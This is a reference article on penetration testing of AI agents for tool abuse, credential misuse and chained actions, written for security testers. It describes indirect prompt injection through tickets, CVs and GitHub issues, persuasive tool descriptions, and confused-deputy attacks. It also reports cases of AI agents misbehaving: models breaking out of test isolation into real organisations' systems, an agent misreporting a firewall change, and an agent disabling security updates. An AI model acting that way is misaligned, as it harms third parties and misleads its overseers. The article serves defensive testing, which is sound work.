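# Testing AI agents for tool abuse, credential misuse and chains of actions across systems

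## What an AI agent deployment is and what a penetration test does

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. Companies now deploy agents that read mail, query databases, run code and change records, and they give them keys and accounts so that other systems will accept their requests. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break a system's security in order to find and report weaknesses. Testers developed the method on networks and websites, where a break-in usually means getting past a barrier. Agents are harder to test in large part because they can do serious damage using only the permissions they were deliberately given.

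### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee gives an agent a harmless task, such as summarising a customer's open support tickets and emailing the summary to the account owner (the colleague who looks after that customer).

The request goes first to an ordinary program, which developers often call the harness. The harness assembles a prompt, a long text with three parts: the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, and a list of the available tools with a description of each. It sends the prompt to the language model. The model can only produce text, so it requests the ticket search by writing a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the values to pass to it, here the customer's number. The harness runs the search and adds the tickets to the next prompt. The model then produces a second tool call, to look up the account owner in the customer database, and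 later a third, with the address and text of an email. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute defines an agent by this loop, as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on each output and puts the result into the next prompt (NIST, 2025).

The ticket system, the customer database and the mail service are integrations, outside services that the agent reads or changes through tool calls. None of them accepts anonymous requests, so the harness attaches a delegated credential to each call. This is a token, key or account that lets the agent act with authority granted by a person or organisation. If the mail token is the employee's own, the email goes out under her name. The database key might belong to an account that much of the company's software shares. Many agents also have a memory. This one could save a note that the account owner likes short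 summaries, and the harness would add the note to prompts weeks later, in conversations with other people.

The mail service checks the token but cannot check the reason for the email. The model receives the tickets, which customers wrote, in the same stream of text as the employee's request.

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom list much the same parts: model, tools, data sources, memory and planning. They warn that each part gives an attacker another place to start. They worry most about privilege and urge strict adherence to least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its present task needs.

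The ticket request requires access only to one customer's tickets and one name from the database, and permission to send one email to one colleague. Organisations often grant agents far more. The agencies give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Carelessness explains some of this, but least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to older software. A payroll program does the same job every month, so an administrator can list the access it needs. An agent's job changes with each request, so the person who sets it up is tempted to grant enough access for every request anyone might make. The extra access enlarges the agent's blast radius, which is everything someone could read, change or destroy through it after a compromise or fault. The agencies advise organisations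 to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but report that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

### What a penetration test does

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, compares a penetration test to a doctor checking for high blood pressure before it does any harm. A penetration test is somewhat riskier than this comparison suggests. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), an older manual that many testers still use, warns that a test can damage systems or put them out of service, and that skilled testers can reduce this risk but never remove it.

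The manual divides penetration testing into four phases. In planning, the parties set goals and rules and get management's written approval, but no testing takes place. Testers call the resulting document the rules of engagement, and it specifies what they may touch, how, when, and with whose permission. In discovery, testers gather information about the target and compare what they find with known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase, they try to exploit those weaknesses. Each success tends to expose new parts of the system, so they return to discovery. Reporting takes place alongside the other three phases.

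A vulnerability scan covers only part of the discovery phase. A scanner automatically checks whether a known weakness might be present and, according to the manual, has a high rate of false alarms. A penetration tester exploits the weakness to confirm that it is real, then finds out what access it gives an attacker. According to NIST, most tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities, on one or more systems, that give more access than any single vulnerability would. This may be the manual's most useful point for testing agents, because agents are built to connect systems.

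Buyers sometimes forget that a penetration test has limits. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, lists time, resources and skills as constraints within which testers measure a system's resistance. A clean result therefore means that these testers did not get in during the time they had. The result also depends on what they know at the start. One of the seven definitions under *penetration testing* in NIST's online glossary has assessors use all available documentation, including source code, while others do not specify what information they use.

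Red teaming is a broader kind of adversarial testing, and the term's meaning has changed over time. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, traces it to military war games and calls the practice mature in cybersecurity but "fuzzier" in AI. In AI, it often means trying to make a model produce harmful text, which need not involve a software flaw. This kind of red teaming might show that the ticket agent will write an abusive email, while a penetration test would check whether one customer can get another customer's tickets mailed to him.

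Several writers think AI red teaming has focused too much on the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the field for its disconnect from decades of security practice and its narrow focus on technical weaknesses in models. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) treat AI red teaming as a specialised practice that developed from cyber red teaming. Microsoft's AI red team describes its aim in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) as emulating real attacks on complete systems, which is close to how a penetration tester would describe the job. AI red teaming and penetration testing increasingly overlap, so a buyer should ask what a given team will attack, whichever term the contract uses.

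"Agentic pentesting" is a worse trap, because it usually means AI agents that carry out penetration tests. The Hacker News' *The Harness Is the Hard Part of Agentic Pentesting* (2026) concerns a commercial product, Pentera Apps, in which AI attacks web applications under the control of a fixed program. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) covers agents that find targets, run exploits and adjust their strategy without human help. Researchers have measured such agents closely. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports on a review of 111 studies, which cites a benchmark where whole attacks succeeded 31% of the time and a research system that reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory environments. Those figures describe how well AI attacks other systems. A company learns nothing from them about whether its own ticket agent will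 leak, and that second question is the subject here. (The two can meet: an attacking agent also holds credentials and calls tools, so somebody ought to test it as well.)

### Why an agent strains the method

On a conventional website, a patient tester can complete discovery by listing the pages and forms the developers wrote. A tester can also list an agent's tools, but not the order in which the agent will use them, because nobody specified it in advance. With twenty tools, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five calls, not counting the different values each call can contain. Most of these sequences are senseless and the model would never produce them, but the tester has no document showing which ones are likely. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may chain tools in sequences that nobody anticipated.

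The same agent can also behave differently on identical inputs, because many models pick each next word partly by chance. This makes it harder to treat a successful exploit as confirming a vulnerability and a failed one as evidence against it. An attack that fails once may work later with nothing changed, so testers have to repeat each attack and report how often it succeeds. The agencies also say that an agent may change its behaviour during an evaluation.

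The agent also has real authority, so if testers get the ticket agent to send an email, someone receives it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM researchers' 2025 tests of two commercial agent products. For the first product, the researchers worked on a copy in an isolated environment to avoid affecting live customers. They also had the application's code and a diagram of its infrastructure. They say the code only made the work faster, and that a determined attacker could have inferred similar information from outside.

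An agent's authority also makes it harder to decide what counts as a finding. When a website shows one customer another's invoices, it has broken its own access rules, and everyone agrees that this is a bug. But Microsoft, in *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, points out that an agent can be "working as designed" while it takes steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. In such a case, the token is valid and the tool works as described. Only the organisation can decide whether the agent should have had that token for that task, though testers can raise the question.

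### Prompt injection, and what comes after it

Most public discussion of agent security concerns prompt injection, which is placing text where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker is the person using the system, such as an employee who types something into the ticket agent to override the developer's standing instructions. In indirect injection, a third party plants the text in material the agent will later read, as a customer could do by writing a ticket. NIST observes that the user is often the victim in indirect injection.

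Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They write that people had until then assumed the attacker would be the person typing to the model. Their explanation, which still holds, is that the line between data and instructions blurs once a program feeds retrieved documents to a model.

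Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by writing queries so that user input is never treated as a command. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this fix does not carry over to language models. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains an instruction to approve it. The model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far and, unlike a database, does not separate instructions from data such as the CV. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to favour the real instructions, marking which passages are data, or trying to detect attacks, but he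 thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fix the problem in the way that they fixed SQL injection. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, of the security non-profit OWASP, was still calling it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

If that is right, readers of a test report should already assume that the agent is open to prompt injection, and the report needs to tell them what the agent can do next. David C equates the impact with the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. He calls the model an inherently confusable deputy, after the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority.

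Two deployments can use the same model and receive the same hostile ticket but give the agent different permissions. In the first, the agent can read only this customer's tickets and can only draft an email, which the employee sends herself. The attacker can corrupt the summary, a small but real harm because people tend to trust a fluent summary. In the second, the agent can read every customer's tickets and send mail to any address, so the attacker may steal all of those tickets.

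David C passes on a design rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The ticket agent could nearly follow this rule. The harness would look up the account owner, set that owner's address as the only permitted recipient, and only then let the model read the tickets. The rule is more limiting when the right next step depends on what the ticket says, as it does for many useful requests.

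IBM's first test shows how much of an attack's damage can occur after the injection. IBM tested an assistant that fixes reported bugs in software projects. Because one tool was weakly restricted, someone who had permission only to file a bug report could steer the assistant into running commands on its host machine. That machine was poorly isolated, so the testers could use it to reach stored copies of other projects.

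Some failures involve no injection. The agencies give an example with no attacker, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they cause restarts. In Microsoft's summary of OWASP's ten main risks for agents, only the first entry, the hijacking of an agent's goal, mentions injected instructions. The others include misused tools, abused credentials, tampered components and faults that spread from one agent to the next.

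The second IBM test is the clearest case. The product let users build their own agents and write custom tools, which they could run directly from a debugging screen. Code entered there ran on the company's servers without passing through the language model, so any caution the model had learned in training offered no protection. A test made up only of hostile prompts would have missed that screen. Eykholt and colleagues found that the code could make unrestricted connections to the outside world and that data from earlier sessions remained in storage, where another user might find it. Tighter isolation and clearing storage after each session would have fixed most of this.

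## Deciding what the test covers

Before attacking a deployment, a tester has to work out what it contains, who might want to attack it, and which outcomes the company could not tolerate. These make up the scope, which goes into the rules of engagement.

### Listing what is there

The inventory starts with the agents, and the client's count of them may be wrong. When OWASP (2025) released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the list's co-lead Keren Katz said that companies are already exposed to attacks on agents, often without knowing they are running any. Katz works for Tenable, a security vendor, so she has some interest in the problem being common. But a tester can easily check the client's list against the keys the client has bought from model providers and the applications that employees have connected to their mail.

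ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend a trusted registry in which every agent has its own identity. They advise organisations to compare the registry periodically with the agents running, and to refuse access to any agent or key missing from it. If a registry exists, the tester can start with it and report every discrepancy as a finding.

For each agent, the tester then writes down the tools, the credential behind each tool and the integration it reaches. An inventory for the ticket agent might look like this:

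| Tool | Credential | What the credential permits | Who can influence the text that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket search | An account created for the agent | Reading every customer's tickets | Any customer |
| Account owner lookup | A database key shared with other company software | Reading and changing all customer records | Sales staff |
| Send email | The employee's own mail token | Reading and sending all her mail | Anyone who writes to her, if the agent reads replies |
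| Save a note to memory | None outside the harness | Adding text to later prompts | Anyone whose text the agent has read |

The most surprising entries tend to be in the third column. The key behind the lookup tool could change every customer record, even though the tool seems harmless because it returns only one colleague's name. A tester who listed only the tools would miss this. The last column shows where hostile text can get in.

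It also helps to note which actions can't be undone, since a sent email is harder to take back than a draft. The agencies suggest classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

The tester can check the inventory for gaps against the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). The guide divides what an attacker can reach into the agent's control system, its knowledge base, its goals and instructions, its connections to outside systems, and its messages to other agents. The inventory should also include any route that bypasses the model, such as an administrator's console.

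### Naming the attackers

Attackers start with different levels of access and knowledge, so the tester needs accounts and information that match the attacker being simulated. An outsider has no account and can only leave text or files where the agent will read them. In one example from the six agencies, a phishing email contains instructions for a mail-reading agent to download malware. To simulate an outsider attacking the ticket agent, the tester needs only the public form for opening a ticket.

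An ordinary user can give the agent instructions directly and wants it to do something that his own account cannot. If it complies, it has become a confused deputy. The tester needs a low-privilege account for this, and a list of what that account can do without the agent, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the agent added anything. (IBM's testers started from roughly this position.)

Users and insiders are hard to separate. The agencies describe a "malicious insider" who asks a software-update agent to apply a routine patch and delete the firewall logs in the same request. The agent obeys because it can write to the whole file system and does not check whether the requester belongs to the privileged IT group. Either adding that check or removing the agent's write access to the logs would have stopped him. But an ordinary user could have tried the same request. For a test, the useful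 difference is that an insider knows more about the system, so a tester playing one should get the architecture diagrams and the agent's standing instructions.

A compromised supplier can attack from inside the deployment. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation adds an outside scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, and gives the component broad access at start-up without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker who takes over the component can use sensitive account functions, because the agent relies on old authorisation decisions instead of checking each request. Poor separation then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Testers can reproduce this without attacking the supplier by replacing the component with their own hostile version in an isolated copy of the deployment.

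A company's standing invitation to outside researchers may not cover all this. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), for example, excludes compromises involving an insider, social engineering, hijacked software dependencies and adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, although Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks at a separate address. These limits are sensible for outsiders, but applied to an agent deployment they would rule out testing attacks by insiders, many attacks through suppliers and most prompt injection. Someone would have to commission those tests separately.

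### Stating what must not happen

"No customer's ticket may reach another customer or an outside address" is a good test objective because it describes an event that a tester can try to cause and a reader can recognise. It applies whether the cause is an injected instruction, a stolen key or a mistake. "The agent must resist manipulation" is a much weaker objective, because nobody can say exactly when the agent has failed it. The agencies advise operators to give agents explicit "do-not-do" rules. Where such rules exist, each one can serve as a test objective.

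To find outcomes that nobody has thought to forbid, the agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its security extension. They reason that risks in agent systems often come from how components interact, which inspecting each component separately would miss.

An STPA analyst starts from the losses the organisation cannot accept, such as the exposure of customer data, and works backwards. She draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each control action, she then asks whether a loss could result if the action does not happen when needed, happens when it should not, comes too early, too late or out of order, or stops too soon or lasts too long.

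For example, the account owner might never receive the ticket agent's email, a stranger might receive it, or it might go out before the employee has read it. The question about duration makes little sense for a single email, but it does apply to the permission to send one, which could outlast the task. All of these problems could occur even if every component is working correctly.

A full analysis takes time, and for an agent with three tools, a long conversation with whoever runs the support desk would probably produce most of the same list. That person should be involved either way, because a security team can see that the agent can issue refunds but may not know that refunds above a certain amount always need a second signature.

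### Three public lists

Testers rarely start from a blank page. Three public documents set out what can go wrong with agents, and they serve different purposes.

OWASP published its list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. Its review board included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. OWASP offers the list as a starting point for builders, defenders and decision-makers. As Microsoft summarises them, the risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. The list is useful for explaining to an organisation's board why the test is worth paying for, but it does not tell a tester which tests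 to run.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, released its guide for that second purpose in May 2025. The guide began as an internal project at Huang's company, DistributedApps.ai, and became a joint effort with OWASP AI Exchange, another OWASP project. It is mainly for experienced red teamers, penetration testers and agent developers. It gives test requirements and steps for each of twelve categories, often with sample prompts. Huang and his contributors deliberately leave out threat modelling, risk ranking and detailed repair plans, so testers have to get their priorities elsewhere. They also warn that some methods are emerging practice and may need tools still in development.

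*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is advice from six agencies for organisations that build, buy or run agents, especially in government and critical infrastructure. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May 2026. The guidance sorts risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Most of it is about controls. The agencies recommend penetration tests of agents' behaviour but do not explain how to run them. For a tester, the document is most useful as a list of defences that should be present.

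The table shows where each document puts the three problems that this reference is about.

| | OWASP: ten risks | Cloud Security Alliance: twelve categories | ASD's ACSC and partners: five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | An entry of its own, with unexpected code execution listed separately | No category of its own; mostly under control hijacking, critical system interaction and goal manipulation | Mainly structural risks, with manipulated agents under behaviour risks |
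| Credential misuse | An entry of its own, identity and privilege abuse | Authorisation and control hijacking; misuse of inherited roles also under untraceability | Mainly privilege risks; permissions checked only at start-up fall under design and configuration |
| Action chains | Unsafe chaining under tool misuse; spreading faults under cascading failures | Mainly impact chain and blast radius; altered task sequences under goal manipulation | Unexpected sequences under behaviour risks; cascades under structural risks |

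Credentials are easy to find in all three, but the wording affects what a tester would look for. Microsoft's summary of OWASP's entry describes someone exploiting delegated trust or inherited credentials. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes agents that unintentionally reuse, escalate or leak credentials, which requires no attacker. A test should look for both deliberate exploitation and unintentional misuse.

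Action chains are the hardest to place. Much of what the lists say about them concerns cascades, in which a fault or compromise in one component spreads to others. But a chain of permitted calls can do harm without any fault. The ticket agent is allowed to search tickets and send email. If it searches one customer's tickets and emails the results to another customer, it leaks data even though both calls worked correctly. All three documents touch on this problem, but none gives it a separate heading, so someone using the headings as a checklist could tick off "cascading failures" without testing a chain of permitted calls.

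The Cloud Security Alliance's twelve categories also include exhausting an agent's resources and making its actions untraceable, neither of which appears by name in OWASP's ten. OWASP has entries for code execution and the exploitation of human trust, which are not among the Alliance's categories.

Agreement among the lists is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share people and sources. Huang led the Alliance's guide and also contributed to OWASP's list. The six agencies refer readers to OWASP for threat modelling and include its agent list in their further reading. None of the three lists shows how often each problem occurs in practice, so the inventory and the forbidden outcomes are a better guide to how a tester should divide ten days of work.

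### Rules of engagement for agents

After choosing what to attack, the client and tester have to agree on where to run the test. An isolated copy is safer than the live system and often more informative, because testers can repeat an attack a hundred times, clear the agent's memory between attempts and let a destructive action finish. The six agencies recommend using such sandboxes before an agent goes into production.

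But developers may give the copy a new key with narrow permissions, while the live agent still uses an old one that gives access to everything. The live agent may also have months of saved notes in its memory that the copy lacks. A reasonable compromise is to attack the copy, compare its permissions and settings with those of the live system, and confirm a few findings on the live system at an agreed hour, using only reversible actions.

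Testers also need to check that an isolated copy really is isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of how well its models could break into computers in a simulated network. The tests depended on the same kind of separation, though they were not tests of a deployed agent. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access. They had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environment, and models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

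Anthropic found the three incidents in July 2026, in a review of 141,006 runs. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic concludes that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped expose the problem sooner. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. Isolation can fail even when it is set up correctly. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

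Invented data protects real customers and makes results easier to prove. The tester can create two fictional customers, put a unique phrase in one customer's ticket, and look for that phrase in the other's mailbox. Finding it there proves that information leaked between the two customers.

Every address the agent might write to should belong to the test. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and a model extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of real data. Using the domain names that internet standards reserve for testing and examples avoids this particular accident.

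Some real data may still appear, and the rules should cover that. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, to keep no data, and to report any they reach by accident. The first request is hard to follow in an agent test, because the agent chooses its own next step and may fetch a thousand records when the tester wanted one. Limits on how much each tool can return are therefore more dependable than the tester's restraint.

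Stop conditions set out when testing must halt and who can halt it. Obvious ones are the appearance of real personal data, a connection to a system outside the scope, and a message to a real person. Testers shouldn't rely on the agent's own judgement instead. In Anthropic's incidents, one model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer one stopped. Anthropic has since built an automatic stop, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When a classifier detects a model aggressively probing or leaving its test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access, the system blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. For a deployed agent, halting should also mean withdrawing the test credentials and cancelling scheduled jobs, such as queued emails, which may otherwise run after the test has stopped.

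Consent is harder to arrange when an agent's integrations belong to other companies, as they often do. A client can authorise attacks on its own agent but not on its mail provider. GitHub says in its legal terms for researchers that it cannot authorise out-of-scope testing on behalf of third parties, and Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes systems that its suppliers own. HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other companies, offers a standard promise that organisations can adopt. They agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to support researchers if third parties pursue claims over authorised work. This protects researchers after a complaint, but it does not provide the third party's consent.

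The tester needs to distinguish between using a service and attacking it. Having the ticket agent send an ordinary email to a test mailbox is normal use of the client's account, though the provider's terms may still limit volume or content. Trying to break the provider's login requires the provider's written permission. If permission is slow or impossible to get, the tester can build a simple imitation of the service that accepts the same tool calls and records them. This shows what the agent would have sent but doesn't test the provider's own security.

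The rules should also state when the testers may publish. Anthropic's bug bounty policy, published through HackerOne, rewards researchers for reporting flaws. It supports publication but asks them to disclose nothing until they have written confirmation from the company.

### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 involved many of these points. Cathedral, a security startup, used its own AI agents to look for weaknesses at Anthropic under that bug bounty programme. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), which drew on a draft report reviewed by the Washington Post, the agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. They got in through vulnerabilities in third-party business software.

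Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including ones with business contacts and some basic account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights, and that they had earlier tried for several days to break its own software and failed. It also accused Cathedral of violating the programme's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity.

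A Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), gives more of each side's case. Cathedral said it had followed best practice and accessed as little data as possible. It presented the result as a warning to every American company about ordinary business software. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, and that Anthropic's own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better, though he called the risk common and difficult.

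Cathedral used AI agents to attack a company's systems, rather than testing an agent deployment. The episode is relevant here because it involved third-party software. A weakness in such software can expose the company that connects to it, so a client will want it in scope, but the client cannot give permission on the supplier's behalf. It is unclear from the public accounts whether Cathedral broke the rules. A complete log of the agents' actions, shared with the client during the test, would have left much less in dispute.

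## Testing for unsafe tool calls

Once the scope is settled, testing can start with single tool calls, the smallest actions an agent takes. A call is unsafe if carrying it out would cause harm the organisation wants to prevent, even if the agent had permission to make it. Each call goes through five steps. The model selects a tool and then fills in the values. A program checks whether to allow the call, the tool runs, and the harness returns the result to the model. A tester who knows which step went wrong can usually suggest the right fix.

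### The five steps

The model selects a tool by reading the names and descriptions in its prompt. Many agents get these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a public standard for describing tools to models and carrying the models' calls to those tools. The MCP specification's page *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled". The model can choose the wrong tool. For example, if the ticket agent has one tool for replying to customers and another for writing to colleagues, it might confuse them. To check selection, a tester gives the agent ordinary requests as well as hostile ones and compares the tools it calls with the tools each task needed.

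Testers can often begin by asking the agent which tools it has. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of tests against deployed agents. It reports that many of the company's red team's most damaging attacks depended on such details, which the testers could often get just by asking.

Each tool also has a schema, a formal description of the values it accepts. A schema can require an email address in the address field, but it can't ensure that the address belongs to the account owner rather than a thief, so the software behind the tool has to check the rest. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires tool servers, the programs that carry out the calls, to validate every input, but developers often neglect this. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, examined 24 published flaws in MCP software and attributed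 18 to poor input checking. One was in Anthropic's server for git, a system that stores the history of a software project. Operators could confine the server to one project, but it did not properly check whether a call pointed outside that project. Anthropic has since added the missing check. Testers look for such gaps by trying values just inside the intended limit and values just outside it, such as another customer's number.

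If the tool rejects a value, such as a date in the wrong format, the standard advises returning the error message to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. A tester should therefore let the agent retry several times before recording that the tool blocked a harmful call.

The permission check may run in the harness, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the service that the tool reaches. The tester needs to find out what each check covers. Some checks only confirm that the agent's account may use the tool, while better ones also cover the values in the call and who made the request. The tester should look for ways around the check and see what happens when the checking program breaks down. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a design in which any such breakdown blocks the call.

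When the tool runs, the tester needs evidence from outside the model, because an agent may report disabling a firewall when it did nothing, or refuse a request after already making the call. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) describes this problem in PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for automated red teaming. PyRIT can send a model hundreds of requests to misuse a tool and score the replies, but it cannot detect whether any call took place. The Alliance advises testers to record the calls and compare them with what the model wrote.

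For tools that fetch web pages, *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) recommends placing a unique phrase at an address the tester controls and counting the attack as successful only if the phrase appears in the agent's reply. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, and three similar agents. They monitored the operating system itself for forbidden file changes and network connections, and restored each machine to a clean state before every attack. Their method catches an action even if the agent later undoes it.

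In the last step, the harness puts the tool's result into the next prompt. The result may contain hostile instructions, or much more data than the task needed. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested kept the results of successive tools in one shared context, so the output of one tool could influence the next call. The researchers suggest giving each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs. A tester can check this step by planting a harmless instruction in a ticket to see whether it changes the agent's next call, and by counting the records each search returns.

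### Four faults that can look alike

If the ticket agent sends a customer's tickets to a stranger, at least four faults could be the cause, and the record of tool calls helps to tell them apart.

| Fault | What the record might show | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent used the tool for replying to customers when it should have written to a colleague | Clearer descriptions and fewer tools for each task |
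| Right tool, harmful values | The agent used the correct mail tool with the stranger's address | A check on the address before the tool runs |
| Tool broader than its purpose | A search for one customer returned every customer's tickets, and the agent included them in a legitimate reply | A narrower tool with narrower permissions |
| Misleading description | The agent chose an outside supplier's summarising tool, which sent the tickets to the supplier | Removal of the tool, and review of descriptions before installation |

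Harmful argument values and overly broad tools often occur together. The agent could email the stranger only because the mail tool accepted any address. The tester should report both problems, because limiting the tool to the account owner's address removes the need for a filter that has to judge every address correctly.

Misleading tool descriptions are less familiar to most testers. Descriptions look like documentation, but models use them to decide what to do, so whoever writes them has some control over the agent. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers offered models two identical tools but added one sentence of self-praise to one tool's description. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used that tool more than seven times as often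 as the other.

Those models are now old, and a tester should repeat the measurement with whatever model the client uses. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) offers a better design. It includes pairs of tools in which the praised one is worse, because it either lacks something the task needs or asks for data the task doesn't need. A preference between identical tools does little harm by itself, but the client has a security problem if praise can lead the agent to choose a tool that collects unnecessary customer data.

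The six agencies recommend describing all tools in one consistent format without persuasive language, and restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. They also warn about attackers who publish malicious tools under names similar to legitimate ones. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires that programs connecting to tools treat a tool's annotations (optional notes about its behaviour) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Microsoft advises companies to treat tool descriptions as code and watch them for changes. A supplier could rewrite a description after the client has approved the tool.

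### The update agent and the firewall logs

A tool call can be unsafe even when every step works as intended. For example, the six agencies' update agent deleted the firewall logs while installing a patch because an employee outside the privileged IT group asked for both. Those logs record network connections, so deleting them could hide an intrusion.

The agent selects suitable tools and gives them correct values, which identify the real patch and the real logs. The permission check succeeds because the agent's account may write anywhere. The deletion works, and the model receives an accurate report of it. A tester looking for a malfunction would find none. The fault is that the organisation gave the permission to the agent without tying it to the person asking.

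A tester can expose the fault with two accounts, one inside the IT group and one outside it. On a test machine with copied logs, the tester uses each account to request the patch alone, the deletion alone, and both together. If the agent treats the two accounts identically, it is ignoring who made the request. If it refuses the deletion alone but carries it out alongside the patch, the refusal probably came from the model's judgement, since a fixed rule would have blocked the deletion both times.

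ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend checking permission anew for each request and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The two simplest fixes are to check who is asking and to remove the agent's write access to the logs. An identity check would stop this employee, but not a dishonest member of the IT group or a hidden instruction that the agent reads while working for an honest one. Removing write access would stop all three, and little would be lost because an ordinary scheduled program can clear old logs.

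An identity check also fails if the model can alter the identity. If the model fills in the requester's name as one of the values in the call, an attacker may persuade it to fill in a different name. In the design in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, the platform attaches the agent's identity to each call, outside the values that the agent controls. The requester's identity needs the same protection. (Testing stolen or borrowed credentials is a further task.)

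### IBM's tests of two commercial products

IBM's 2025 tests provide the most detailed public account of tool abuse in commercial agents. Eykholt and colleagues thought proprietary products might have fewer or subtler flaws than open-source agents because companies review them more strictly.

The first product, the bug-fixing assistant, works with GitHub, a site where developers store code and report bugs in posts called issues. When a developer adds a special tag to an issue, the assistant copies the project to its own server. One or more agents then look for the faulty code and suggest a fix, and a vote or another model picks the best suggestion. If the developer has turned on editing, more agents write the fix, which the assistant posts for the developer to review.

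The testers considered two kinds of attacker, contributors and owners. Contributors can read a project and open issues but cannot change its code, so they have to write a hostile issue and wait for the project's owner to tag it. Owners can change the code of a project registered with the assistant, so they can also plant hostile material in that code. Either might want to read or damage other people's projects, or take over the machines running the assistant. The testers had the assistant's code, but they assumed that attackers could see only the assistant's output.

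The testers found that a contributor could corrupt the assistant's recommendations by putting a false error report in an issue. The assistant compared the report with the project's code and, when the two disagreed, often treated the report as correct. It could then change its working copy and recommend a harmful repair. The original project stayed safe until a developer accepted the repair, but the testers could hide instructions from human readers while the model still received them. The product's developers had regarded tagging an issue as consent to everything the assistant then did. When an attack failed, the assistant posted detailed feedback, so an attacker could practise on their own project before trying a more valuable one.

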